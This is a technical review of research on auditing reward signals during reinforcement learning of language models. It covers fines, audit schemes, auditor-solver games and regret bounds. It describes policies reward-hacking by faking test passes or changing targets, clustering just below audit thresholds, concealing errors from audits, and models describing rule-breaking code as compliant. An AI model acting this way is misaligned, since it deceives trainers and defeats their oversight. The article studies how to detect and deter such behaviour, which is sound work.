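| Every output, without fines | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −26% |

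The three random conditions with fines had the same expected fine, but the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit probability (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Equal expected fines therefore did not deter equally. Rare audits with large fines halved the unbacked share, so they discouraged the policy from collecting undeserved reward, but its responses were hardly better than with no audits.

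Wang and colleagues attribute part of this result to noise from large penalties. Their training method did not divide advantages by the standard deviation. The most negative advantage was −28.7 with 2% audits, −7.5 with 20% audits and −1.3 with no audits, so a few penalised outputs dominated the updates in which they appeared.

More frequent audits also replace more of the small model's scores, so the comparison doesn't only test certainty against severity. Suppose the small model gives an output a score of 2, the larger models give it 0.5, and the tolerance is 1. The expected fine is 0.5 whether the trainer audits 2% or 20% of such outputs. But the average reward is 1.47 at 2% and 1.20 at 20%, because the trainer replaces the 2 with 0.5 ten times as often.

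Wang and colleagues audited 5% of outputs without fines to measure the effect of better scores alone. The win rate rose by 1.4 points, about a third of the gain with fines, and they conclude that deterrence explains most of the effect. They did not try audits without fines at 20%, where the better scores would have been four times as common, so it is unclear how much of the advantage of frequent audits comes from deterrence.

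Most of the gain also came from raising the audit rate from 2% to 5%, which increased the win rate by 3.7 points. Quadrupling the audit rate to 20% added only 0.5 points. The results are therefore stronger evidence against very rare audits than for very frequent ones. They come from one small policy and one small reward model.

Two common fixes that need no audits lowered the win rate. Penalising long responses reduced it to 60.4%, and rewarding each response with the lower score from two small reward models reduced it to 61.4%.

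### Audits that a policy can predict

In the targeted condition, the trainer audited an output whenever the small Qwen reward model scored it far higher than the small Llama one did. A large disagreement suggests that the policy has found a weakness in one of the reward models. The researchers set the threshold to select 5% of the original policy's outputs.

Targeted audits produced the highest win rate of any partial scheme, but they used more audits than planned. As the policy changed, the two reward models disagreed more often, and the audited share rose to 8.2%. The gain per thousand audits was almost the same for targeted audits (0.26 points) as for random audits at 5% (0.28 points). The difference in final win rate, about 2 points, could be due to chance. A trainer limited to a fixed number of audits would have to keep adjusting the threshold for targeted audits, whereas random auditing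 keeps the audited share constant.

A policy can also learn to stay just below a fixed threshold. Tax economists have found that reported incomes cluster around points where the tax rate changes. They measure this clustering by comparing the number of taxpayers near such a point with a smooth curve fitted to the rest of the distribution. Wang and colleagues applied the same method to the disagreement between the two reward models. Under targeted audits, 3.7% more outputs than expected fell just below the threshold, compared with 0.1% under random audits.

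This is weak evidence of evasion, because the confidence interval for the difference (−0.2 to 7.6 points) includes zero. The number of audits also rose, so the policy did not escape them on a large scale. But the scheme does create an incentive to evade audits, because an output just below the threshold keeps its full initial score, while a similar one just above it may be penalised.

A general argument for spreading audits evenly when people can adapt to them comes from *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2021). The paper studies agencies that allocate resources such as housing partly based on what applicants report about themselves. Applicants whose scores reach a threshold get the resource, but anyone an audit catches lying loses it and pays a fine. In this setting, the best use of a fixed audit budget is to give everyone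 who could have gained by lying the same chance of being audited.

Suppose that 100 applicants could have gained by lying, the agency can audit 20 of them, the resource is worth 1 and the fine is 4. If each applicant is equally likely to be audited, a lie earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 on average. If the agency instead audits half of the applicants with 40% probability and never audits the rest, a lie that places someone in the unaudited half earns 1, so applicants will choose lies that put them there.

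The proof assumes that applicants can tell any lie equally easily. A policy cannot switch as easily from one error to another, because training reinforces only errors that the policy already sometimes makes. Concentrating audits on its current errors can therefore work better than the theorem suggests, at least until its outputs shift.

### When the auditor also responds to rewards

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a program chose outputs to audit at random, at a fixed rate. The rate may fall if the auditor is a person paid for finding errors, or a second model rewarded in training for finding them. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a game between a solver, which produces answers, and an auditor, which decides whether to examine them.

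A wrong answer brings the solver an extra benefit Ω, for instance because the ordinary reward favours confident guesses. The solver receives r_A for a correct or unaudited answer and r_M for an error that an audit exposes. Errors therefore pay as long as

Ω > (audit probability) × (r_A − r_M)

The auditor earns r_catch for exposing an error and pays r_audit for every audit, plus r_fp if the answer turns out to be correct. If a share h of answers is correct, the average gain from an audit is

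(1 − h) × r_catch − h × r_fp − r_audit

When nearly all answers are correct, this is negative, so the auditor does best by not auditing. Errors then pay again, their number rises, and auditing becomes worthwhile once more. If r_catch exceeds r_audit and the penalty is large enough for full auditing to deter errors, the only point at which neither side gains by changing is

share of correct answers = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

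audit probability = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

This is a mixed equilibrium, meaning that both sides vary their behaviour at random. The solver's error rate depends only on the auditor's rewards, and the audit probability depends only on the solver's. Suppose that Ω is 0.5 and the solver gets 1 for any answer not exposed as wrong. The auditor gets 10 for catching an error and loses 1 for each audit, with no further penalty for auditing a correct answer. Raising the solver's penalty for an exposed error from 1.5 to 24 then reduces the share of answers audited from 20% to 2%, but the error rate stays at 10%.

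In this example, errors would fall to 1% only if the auditor's reward for each error it caught were 100 times the cost of an audit. Penalising the auditor by 5 for every correct answer it audits would instead lower the share of correct answers to 60%.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that two models learning from these rewards will not generally settle at the equilibrium, so they change the rewards as training proceeds. A controller applies one of several reward schemes for a while, scores the results and selects again, favouring schemes that have recently worked well. A correct answer that the auditor leaves alone scores 1, a caught error 0.5, declining to answer 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed error −1.

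The experiment used programming problems and two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The solver wrote a program or declined, and the auditor could write one test that it expected the program to fail. The controller chose among eight reward schemes during 80 rounds of training.

| Training | Wrong programs, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
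| Solver and auditor, fixed reward for correctness | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed detailed rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |

On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, changing the rewards also led to fewer wrong programs than the fixed reward for correctness (56.8% against 84.0%). But the model declined more often, so it solved fewer problems overall, and it did worse than the original model on the paper's own measure.

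Each method had only one training run. More importantly, the researchers ran a full set of tests on every program to determine the rewards. The experiment suggests that changing rewards can help two models train together, but it does not test whether the method keeps an auditor working when strong checks are scarce.

A trainer can avoid the auditor's loss of motivation more simply by fixing the audit probability in advance and choosing which outputs to audit at random, regardless of what recent audits found. This guarantees how often the auditor checks outputs, but not that the auditor checks them carefully.

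### Errors that a policy can conceal

Random audits are less effective if the policy can tell which outputs the trainer will examine, a problem Joshua Gans and Richard Holden analysed in *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* (September 2026). In the model in *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026), random oversight deters the agent only if the agent cannot learn of the audit before acting.

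If the policy can recognise even some audits in advance, the trainer needs a larger penalty to deter errors. Suppose the trainer audits 20% of outputs and the policy recognises half of those audits in advance. The policy can behave honestly in those cases and cheat in the rest. The trainer audits only one in nine of the remaining outputs, so the penalty needed rises from 1.5 to 3.5.

In ordinary training, the trainer can choose what to audit after the policy has finished its output. Zhu and colleagues note that an audit done entirely after an action cannot warn the policy beforehand. Avoiding a warning is harder with an agent at work, because the overseer may need to decide on a risky step before the agent takes it. Even without a warning, a policy can learn from training which kinds of output are audited. If the trainer audits only mathematics problems, for example, the policy can become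 careful in mathematics and careless elsewhere.

*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, a paper on the economic theory of oversight, considers a principal who hides from an AI system whether a task is real or a test. A system with aims of its own might then reveal them during a test, or might behave as the principal wants because the task could be a test.

A policy can also make its errors harder for audits to find. If it can hide an error from half of the audits, a 20% audit probability is effectively 10%, and deterrence requires a penalty of 4 instead of 1.5. The heavier penalty also makes hiding more valuable. Hiding an accepted error raises its average reward by 0.25 at a penalty of 1.5 and by 0.5 at a penalty of 4. Responding to hidden errors with harsher penalties may therefore encourage more hiding, and more thorough audits would be safer.

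Current models sometimes disguise such errors. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested whether language models would break the specification to pass programming tests. In 22% of reports, the models described rule-breaking code as compliant, and 33% of solutions presented a special case as if it were a general rule. An auditor who relied on the models' accounts would have missed much of the cheating. According to the paper, monitoring a model's reasoning is only a partial solution, because training against a monitor can teach the model to hide its intentions.

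### Does a policy calculate incentives?

One objection to applying this economics to training is that Becker assumes an offender who knows the law and decides whether to break it, whereas a policy learns only from the outputs it produces and may not represent audits or fines.

Agarwal and colleagues avoid the objection by saying that a policy has an incentive to do something if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. The average reward of a behaviour then matters, as it does in economics, because it determines whether the average update makes the behaviour more or less likely.

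Earlier experiments support this modest version of the analogy. In Bottman and Oblomkov's tests, comparing the average rewards of bluffs and honest attempts predicted well which policies would collapse. In Li and colleagues' programming experiment, the penalty was as far below the reward for failure as the reward for a pass was above it. With such a penalty, an accepted error earns less on average than a failure only if the trainer audits more than half of the passes. Li and colleagues audited a third, and accepted errors persisted.

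The analogy is less reliable when audits are rare, because a policy learns about penalties only by receiving them. Suppose one output in a thousand uses a new trick and each training step has 512 outputs. With 2% audits, the first penalty arrives after about 98 steps on average, by which time training has rewarded the trick about 49 times. With 20% audits, it arrives after about 10 steps and four rewards. A larger penalty is meant to make up for rarer audits, but the trick may spread through the policy's outputs before the first penalty arrives.

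The better results with frequent audits fit this account but don't prove it, because an offender who enjoyed taking risks would also have been deterred more by frequent, mild fines. One who cared only about averages would have responded equally to all three fines. The extreme advantage values explain the results more directly, because they show how rare fines disrupted the training updates. Clustering below an audit threshold wouldn't require planning either, because outputs just below it earn more on average than similar ones just above it, which is enough for training to favour them.

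Models may also respond to audits they have only been told about. In the registered study in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, a stated threat of review deterred one of the models from cheating, while a single sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them, with or without pressure to pass the tests. The experiments changed only the prompts and did not train the models with audits or penalties.

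## Which outputs to audit with a fixed budget

When Wang and colleagues audited the outputs on which two reward models disagreed, each audit helped about as much as auditing a random output. Other selection rules have reduced the number of checks needed by far more, both in collecting human labels for reward models and in auditing outputs during reinforcement learning.

### Buying human labels

A developer can reduce the human work of labeling comparisons for a reward model by having a language model mark the better response in every pair and asking people to correct only the doubtful labels. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) finds the doubtful labels by training a reward model on the language model's labels and using it to score the same pairs. The reward model learns the general pattern in the labels, so a label is probably right if the response marked as better scores much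 higher than the other, and may be wrong if it scores lower. The method reverses the labels that conflict most strongly with the pattern, sends people the next most doubtful ones, and retrains the reward model on the improved data.

On two public collections of preference data, Xu and colleagues report labels about as accurate as full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the human work. This saving is relative to people labelling every pair, so it includes the work saved by having the language model label the easy ones. The method can miss errors that the language model makes consistently, because the reward model learns them as part of the pattern. As a safeguard, people also review a sample of the confident labels, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data.

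*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes an algorithm that uses a reward model's estimate of its own uncertainty to choose which pairs of responses to compare. With a 9-billion-parameter policy, the algorithm used fewer than 20,000 comparisons and matched the result of standard training with 200,000.

Better selection explains only part of this tenfold reduction in labels. The standard method collected all its comparisons from the starting policy, whereas the new one updated both the policy and the reward model after every 64 comparisons. A larger reward model also simulated the raters, so the saving with real people is unknown. The report's figure of a million labels matching a billion is an extrapolation. Labelling the current policy's own outputs can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, even without better selection.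 In a toy programming task in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) needed about a tenth as many labels with this approach as when they labelled random programs.

These methods collect labels to improve a reward model. An audit during reinforcement learning instead changes the policy's update directly, so the audit's value depends on how strongly the update would otherwise have reinforced an error in the output.

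### How strongly training reinforces an unaudited error

The same accepted error can get a large advantage in one group and almost none in another. Suppose that k of the K outputs in a group pass the cheap check and earn a reward of a, while the others earn b. Li and colleagues show that under GRPO with division by the standard deviation, each pass gets an advantage of

√[(K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)]

To derive this, note that the group's mean reward is b + (a − b)k/K, so a pass lies (a − b)(K − k)/K above it. The standard deviation is (a − b)√[k(K − k)/(K(K − 1))]. Dividing one by the other cancels a − b, so the size of the rewards doesn't matter. (This version of the standard deviation divides by K − 1 instead of K, which makes the advantages slightly smaller than in earlier examples.)

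For a group of 16, the formula gives these values:

| Passes in the group (k) | Advantage of each pass | Total advantage of the passes | Audits needed to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 6.71 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 7.75 | 8 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 6.71 | 12 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

If every pass is an error, a group of 16 outputs with four passes pushes the policy towards errors just as strongly as a group with twelve, but takes a third as many audits to check. A group in which all 16 outputs pass has no effect on the policy.

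Without the division, the advantage of a pass is (a − b)(K − k)/K. It still falls as k rises, but less steeply. With a − b = 1, it drops from 0.94 at one pass to 0.25 at twelve.

### What reward to give a caught error

The trainer can give a caught error the failure reward, b, since the output is wrong. For example, suppose a LeetCode group has four accepted errors and twelve failures, and a pass gets 3.5 and a failure 0.5. The table shows the advantages after the trainer audits all four passes.

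| Reward for a caught error | Advantage of each error | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| No audit (3.5) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| Failure reward (0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Reflected penalty (−2.5) | −1.68 | +0.56 |

With the failure reward, all 16 outputs receive the same reward, so the group contributes nothing to the update. The audits cancel the push towards these four errors, but nothing offsets the push from errors in unaudited groups.

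Li and colleagues therefore use a reward of 2b − a, which is as far below the failure reward as the pass reward is above it. They call this reflection because it flips the sign of every advantage in such a group. The reflected reward is −2.5 in LeetCode and −0.8 in Countdown-Code, where a pass earns 1.2 and a well-formed failure earns 0.2. As a side effect, the update makes the group's ordinary failures more likely, even though they are wrong too.

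If the trainer divides by the standard deviation, any reward below b has almost the same effect on a group like this one, because a smaller penalty also shrinks the standard deviation. In a single LeetCode run, a penalty of −0.25 was enough to suppress accepted errors. Without the division, the size of the penalty matters, and only 2b − a reverses the advantages exactly. A reward between b and a, such as half marks for a suspicious pass, still gives the errors a positive advantage.

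### Fewest passes first

The auditing rule follows from the first table. The trainer sorts the groups by number of passes and audits whole groups, starting with the fewest passes. If the next group does not fit in the remaining budget, the trainer audits it with a probability that makes the expected amount of auditing equal the budget.

Suppose five groups have 1, 2, 4, 6 and 14 passes, and the trainer can audit a third of the 27 passes, which is nine. Auditing the first three groups uses seven of the nine. The remaining two audits would cover a third of the group with six passes, so the trainer audits that whole group with probability 1/3. The group with 14 passes gets no audit.

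Li and colleagues prove that this order is optimal in a limited sense. For a fixed batch of outputs from a fixed policy, it minimises the expected total advantage of the accepted errors. The proof requires four conditions:

- The trainer audits whole groups and gives every caught error the same reward.
- The trainer chooses groups only by their number of passes and by chance.
- The mix of errors and correct outputs in a group may vary at random, but its distribution depends only on the number of passes.
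- The value of an audit is never negative and never rises with the number of passes.

The value of an audit in a group with k passes is

(errors' expected advantage without an audit − errors' expected advantage with one) / k

Under these conditions, the problem is like filling a bag with divisible goods, where the best method is to take the goods worth most per kilogram first. The value is never negative if a caught error earns no more than a pass. The crucial condition is that the value doesn't rise with k.

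This depends on where the errors are. If the passes in each group are either all errors or all correct, the condition holds whenever groups with fewer passes are at least as likely to consist of errors as groups with more. It can fail if a lone pass is usually a rare correct solution to a hard problem, while errors come in large numbers because the policy has learned a trick that nearly always works. Li and colleagues labelled outputs from both environments at various stages of training and compared the order with the best possible choice of whole groups. The order was optimal in 123 of 144 comparisons and very close to optimal in the rest.

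### Results in LeetCode and Countdown-Code

In both environments, training with audits began after the policy had learned to cheat. In LeetCode it supplied its own test function, and in Countdown-Code it changed the puzzle's target number. Accepted errors made up about a quarter of its outputs. Each run lasted 40 steps. The LeetCode runs trained Qwen3-4B on 16 outputs for each of 16 problems per step, with an audit budget of 33% of passes. The Countdown-Code runs trained Qwen2.5-3B on eight outputs for each of 32 puzzles per step, with an audit budget of 28% of passes.

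The table shows the LeetCode results. All of the runs with audits used the reflected penalty.

| Groups audited | Runs | Accepted errors in the last ten steps | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 53.4% | 0 |
| Random order | 3 | 36.3% to 51.7% | 2,451 to 2,714 |
| Fewest passes first | 3 | 0% to 0.2% | 1,314 to 1,385 |

Auditing in random order fails because, if the trainer reverses the advantages in a third of the groups, the other two thirds still push towards errors and outweigh that third. Starting with the groups with the fewest passes concentrates the audits where the push is strongest. In the first five steps, this order also exposed an error in 55% to 63% of audits, compared with 44% to 46% in random order. The number of audits then fell because the budget was a share of the passes and there were fewer false passes.

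In Countdown-Code, errors ended at 0.1% when the audit order put the fewest passes first, and at 50.1% in a single run with random order. The model trained with the fewest-passes-first order also solved 5.3 percentage points more of the new puzzles.

In LeetCode, by contrast, the share of problems solved was nearly the same under both orders, in training and on new problems, even though one order led to fewer accepted errors. The policy mostly replaced false passes with failures that were marked as failures, so a pass became trustworthy again.

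Another set of runs tested the choice of reward. At each step, the trainer audited the eight groups with the fewest passes. With the failure reward, accepted errors ended at 46.4%, no better than the 42.5% from auditing eight random groups. With the reflected penalty, they ended at 0.04%. These are single runs, but the difference between the two rewards is very large.

Even auditing every pass and giving caught errors the failure reward did not reliably prevent accepted errors. They still made up 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% of outputs at the end of three runs, compared with zero in all three under the reflected penalty. This was partly because many correct programs also supplied their own test function and earned the full reward, so training kept reinforcing the habit that produced the errors. With random-order audits, 84% to 95% of outputs eventually supplied their own tests, compared with less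 than 0.4% when the trainer's audits started with the fewest passes.

These results come from two environments, small models and short runs, and nobody has tested whether the errors return over longer training. The strong check was a program that Li and colleagues assumed to be reliable and could run on every output to measure the results. The experiments therefore simulate the scarcity of a strong check but not the other problems of a real one, such as a human expert who overlooks things. If the strong check missed some kinds of error, the same method would push the policy towards making them.

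### How small the budget can be

In LeetCode, a budget of 20% of passes was enough to keep accepted errors low, but 10% was not. Two runs at 20% ended with 0.1% and 0.3% accepted errors, while two runs at 10% ended with 40.2% and 45.0%. The 20% budget used about 62% as many audits as a 33% budget.

The budget needed also depends on when the audits begin. The successful runs started from step 80 of a run without audits. In a pilot that started from step 120, a 20% budget left accepted errors at 31.3%. Delay gives errors more time to spread and may also make the audit order less effective. In the runs that used the failure reward, errors moved into groups where most outputs passed. The share of errors in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%, and by then the groups with the fewest passes contained no more errors than random groups.

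A heavier penalty did not make up for too few audits. At a 10% budget with a penalty of −11.5, errors fell to about 2% midway through the run, climbed to 10.2% by the end, and reached 44.9% within ten steps when training continued. Dividing by the standard deviation limits the effect of a larger penalty. Li and colleagues got better results by enlarging the correction after that division. When they multiplied the change each audit made to the advantages by 3.1, errors fell to 0.04% in a single run at the 10% budget.

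They also tried to predict a run's outcome before it started. They took the starting policy's outputs to about 1,000 prompts and calculated the total advantage that a given auditing scheme would leave on the accepted errors. A negative total predicted that errors would end below 2% of outputs, and a positive total that they would end at 10% or more. The prediction was right for 33 of 39 runs. They recorded the prediction in advance for 16 of the 39, and it was right for 13 of those. The other three ended between the two thresholds.

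These figures make the test look more useful for choosing a scheme than it is. Its sign predicted success or failure, but its size did not show which of two schemes was better. In the pilot from step 120, a more elaborate rule that audited parts of groups had a lower total but ended with more errors, 47.8% instead of 31.3%. Li and colleagues also did not compare the test with a simpler way of predicting the outcome. The test also needs many strong checks of its own. For a related purpose, they labelled 1,000 Countdown-Code groups containing 5,250 passes, more than three times as many as they audited in a typical training run.

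### Why reweighting breaks when rewards are normalised

Auditing groups with the fewest passes first biases the update, because some groups are never audited. Inverse-propensity weighting (the reweight rule) removes this bias from individual rewards, but dividing by the group's standard deviation undoes the correction.

Take a Countdown-Code group with four accepted errors and four failures. With an audit probability of 0.28 and the reflected penalty as the target, a caught error receives

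1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94

If the trainer catches one of the four errors, this reward greatly lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation. The caught error gets an advantage of −2.42, the three uncaught errors get +0.59 each, and the failures get +0.17. The correction needs to be about 3.6 times larger than normal to make up for the skipped audits, but dividing by the standard deviation removes most of that increase.

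Averaged over all the ways the audits could fall, the errors in this group get these advantages:

| Method | Average advantage of an error |
|---|---|
| No audits | +0.94 |
| Audit everything | −0.94 |
| Reweighting at 28%, with division | +0.03 |

Reweighting with the division only cancels the push towards errors and doesn't reverse it. Without the division, reweighting matches full auditing on average. The same difference appeared in one run of each version, where accepted errors ended at 19.1% with the division and 0.8% without it.

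Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman proposed another solution in a 2026 blog post on training coding agents. As Li and colleagues describe it, the trainer normalises first and reweights afterwards. Let A be an output's advantage under the cheap check, A′ its advantage if the trainer audited every pass in its group, and q the probability of auditing the group. The output then gets

A if there is no audit

A + (A′ − A)/q if there is one

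The average is A′. For example, with A = +0.94, A′ = −0.94 and q = 0.25, an error gets −6.58 a quarter of the time and +0.94 otherwise, which averages to −0.94.

### Why the right average was not enough

Both corrected methods suppressed accepted errors in Countdown-Code, but they produced less accurate models. The table compares each model's accuracy on new puzzles with the accuracy of the model trained by auditing the fewest passes first. Every method used the reflected penalty as its target.

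| Method | Passes audited | Runs | Difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit everything | 100% | 3 | −2.2 to +2.1 |
| Reweight individual rewards, without division | 28% | 3 | −11.8 to −6.1 |
| Reweight groups, equal chances | 28% | 3 | −11.5 to −8.0 |
| Reweight groups, favouring few passes | 28% | 1 | −1.2 |

In the last row, changing only the audit probabilities recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the drop seems to come from the randomness of the individual updates and how the trainer distributes the audits. The average update doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, because auditing everything has the same average and did well.

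Answers cut off by the length limit account for at most a small part of the gap. With reweighted rewards, 3% to 14% of answers to new puzzles hit the limit, but only 9 of these 1,779 answers became correct when the model could finish them.

The randomness could harm training because the corrections average out only before the optimiser processes them. The optimiser, which turns gradients into parameter changes, caps very large gradients and rescales the rest, so one large correction may not offset several small pushes in the other direction. The policy also changes after each step, so an unusually noisy update affects which outputs are sampled in later batches.

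Auditing the fewest passes first avoids this source of noise because it doesn't require dividing by a small probability. Auditing whole groups avoids a second source of noise. If a group contains several similar errors and the trainer catches only some of them, which ones the update discourages depends on chance.

Sakib and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite order, favouring groups with more passes, but they had a different aim. They did not train a model. They took a fixed set of attempts at software tasks and looked for the audits that would most precisely estimate the rewards under full testing. Those audits may not be the ones that most strongly discourage errors during training.

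But when Li and colleagues chose audit probabilities to reduce the noise in the advantages (last row of the table), groups with few passes got higher probabilities. If all the passes in a group are errors, auditing them all changes the advantages by the same total amount however many there are, so each audit changes them more when there are few passes. Groups with many passes can be the better choice when a few errors are mixed in with many correct outputs. For instance, if all 16 outputs pass, every advantage is zero, and catching a single error changes all of them. The best order therefore depends on how errors are spread across groups, which a trainer can learn only by auditing some groups of each kind.

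### Predicting which labels would change the update

The number of passes in a group is a rough guide to where audits are useful. In one Countdown-Code run, Li and colleagues instead chose groups by how much an audit would change their advantages, which they could calculate because they already had the strong check's verdicts. This matched the results of auditing the groups with the fewest passes first, but used 648 audits instead of 1,403, mainly because it skipped groups that contained no errors. A trainer who could predict the change without the verdicts could avoid some of those extra audits.

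The measure comes from *When Self-Belief Misleads*, which studies math problems whose answers are expensive to obtain. The cheap check is the policy's own majority vote. A purchased label is the true answer to a problem, so one label is enough to score every output in that problem's group. In LeetCode and Countdown-Code, each audit covered a single output.

The corrective advantage gap measures how much a label would change the update. It is the length of the difference between two lists of advantages, one calculated from the majority answer and one from the true answer:

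gap = ‖A_true − A_majority‖

Suppose five of eight outputs answer 12 and three answer 15. If 12 is right, the gap between the majority-vote advantages and the true advantages is zero, and the label would be wasted. If neither answer is right, the true advantages are all zero and the gap is 2.83. If 15 is right, the majority vote has reversed every advantage and the gap is 5.66, the largest possible.

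Nobody can calculate the gap before buying the label, so the method, called CARE, predicts it. CARE uses two small classifiers that take as input the policy's internal activations, the spread of its answers and the length of its outputs. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right. The trainer keeps the majority answer for the problems where this estimate is highest, giving less weight to those where the classifier's confidence is lower. For the rest, the second classifier predicts the gap. The trainer buys labels where the predicted gap is largest and leaves the remaining problems out of the update.

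The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

| True labels | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% with the largest actual gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20% chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

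Labelling a random fifth of the problems worked no better than labelling none, while CARE closed more than half of the distance to full labelling at every size. Better selection cannot fully explain this, because CARE also beat a method that used the actual gaps to choose which problems to label. That method kept the majority answer for every unlabelled problem, including many wrong ones, whereas CARE left out the doubtful problems. The other selection methods also improved when the researchers trained only on the problems with true labels. Much of CARE's advantage over random labelling may therefore come from discarding bad rewards rather than from choosing better problems to label.

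CARE also never requests labels for the problems where its classifiers are most confident. If the policy gives the same wrong answer nearly every time and the classifier accepts it, no label will reveal the mistake. The classifiers learn from the labels the trainer collects, so they get little evidence about these problems. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first leaves a similar gap, because groups in which every output passes come last. Reserving a small part of the budget for random audits would give the trainer some chance of finding such errors, but would leave fewer audits for problems where errors are already suspected.

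## Learning guarantees when seeing the true reward has a price

The theorem behind auditing the groups with the fewest passes covers one batch of outputs from a fixed policy, so it doesn't limit how much a learner loses over a whole run. Results in online learning do limit this loss for simpler problems where the learner sees only some of its true rewards, and they hold whatever those rewards turn out to be.

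### Regret and guarantees

Suppose a learner makes T decisions and chooses one of n options each time. For each decision, every option has a loss between 0 and 1. For example, a developer with 100 saved versions of a model might choose which version answers each of a million questions, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Regret is the learner's expected total loss minus the total loss of the best single option in hindsight. For example, if the best option would have given 200,000 wrong answers and the learner is expected to give 230,000, the regret is 30,000.

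A guarantee is an upper limit on regret that holds for every possible sequence of losses, so later questions don't have to resemble earlier ones. But the guarantee is only relative, so if all 100 versions are bad, a learner with low regret is about as bad as the best of them.

### Learning from a few labels

In label-efficient prediction, the learner finds out the losses only in rounds where it asks for a label, such as the correct answer to the question. One label reveals the loss of every option. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, established matching upper and lower limits on the regret in this problem. The textbook *Prediction Learning and Games* sets out a simple algorithm for it. Every option starts with a weight of 1, and each round has three steps:

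1. The learner picks an option at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
2. It asks for a label with probability ε = k/T, where k is the number of labels it can afford.
3. If it gets a label, it multiplies each option's weight by e^(−η × loss / ε). Otherwise the weights stay the same.

The learning rate η determines how quickly options lose weight. Dividing the loss by ε, which is inverse-propensity weighting again, makes the estimated loss correct on average.

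The expected regret is then at most

T × √(2 ln n / k)

The proof first shows that the regret is at most Tη/(2ε) + (ln n)/η, where η is the learning rate. The first term grows with η because a single estimated loss can be as large as 1/ε, and a high learning rate lets these noisy estimates change the weights sharply. The second term grows as η shrinks because a low learning rate leaves weight on bad options for longer. Setting η = √(2ε ln n / T) makes the two terms equal, and their sum is the limit above.

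For 100 options and a million rounds, the formula gives these limits:

| Labels | Share of rounds | Regret at most | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 96,000 | 0.096 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 30,300 | 0.030 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 9,600 | 0.0096 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 3,000 | 0.0030 |

The regret per round depends on the number of labels and options, but not on the number of rounds. With ten thousand labels, the learner has the same regret per round whether it makes a million decisions or a billion.

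These limits apply to the average over the algorithm's random choices, so a single run can exceed them. The textbook also gives a limit that holds with any chosen probability. For 10,000 labels and a probability of 95%, that limit is about 223,000, seven times the limit on the average.

No algorithm can do much better on every sequence. With two options, any learner that requests at most k labels has an expected regret of at least 0.14T/√k on some sequence. The proof uses a slightly biased coin, which lands heads with probability either 1/2 + 1/(4√k) or 1/2 − 1/(4√k). For k = 10,000, these probabilities are 50.25% and 49.75%. After k labels, the learner still has at least a 28% chance of predicting the wrong side, and each round on the wrong side adds an average of 1/(2√k) to the regret. The expected regret is therefore at least 0.14/√k per round. The algorithm's proven upper limit for two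 options is about 1.18T/√k. Both limits shrink in proportion to 1/√k, but they differ by a factor of about eight. With more options, the factor is about thirty.

Many sequences are easier than the worst case. If one option never errs, the limit on regret shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k instead of 1/√k. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) proposes changing the probability of asking for a label from round to round. In the paper's simulations with 225 options and 50,000 rounds, the learner asked for a small fraction of the labels, and its regret was only slightly higher than with all of them.

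### The cheapest number of labels

Now suppose that each label has a price d, measured in the same units as the losses. The total cost is at most

T × √(2 ln n / k) + dk

More labels reduce the regret but raise the bill. The sum is smallest at

k = (T² ln n / 2d²)^(1/3)

At that point the regret bound is twice the labelling cost dk, so the total is 3dk. Substituting for k gives 3 × (d T² ln n / 2)^(1/3), which grows in proportion to T^(2/3).

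With a million rounds, 100 options and a price of 1, the learner should buy about 13,200 labels, or 1.3% of rounds. The regret is then at most about 26,400 and the total cost at most about 39,600, whereas labelling every round would cost more than a million. The table keeps the price and number of options fixed and varies the number of rounds.

| Rounds | Labels | Share of rounds | Total cost at most | Cost per round |
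|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 132 | 13% | 396 | 0.40 |
| 1 million | 13,200 | 1.3% | 39,600 | 0.040 |
| 1 billion | 1.32 million | 0.13% | 3.96 million | 0.0040 |

A price of 1 means that a label costs as much as one wrong answer. If a label costs as much as ten wrong answers, the learner should buy only about 2,800 labels in a million rounds, and the limit on the total cost rises to about 85,300. To set the price, someone therefore has to judge how bad an error is compared with an hour of an expert's time.

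### When a check covers only one option

A correct answer to a mathematics problem can be used to score every output for that problem, whereas an audit of a program evaluates only that program. Problems where each check reveals the reward of only the chosen option are called bandits, after the slot machines in the standard example, where a gambler learns only what the chosen machine pays.

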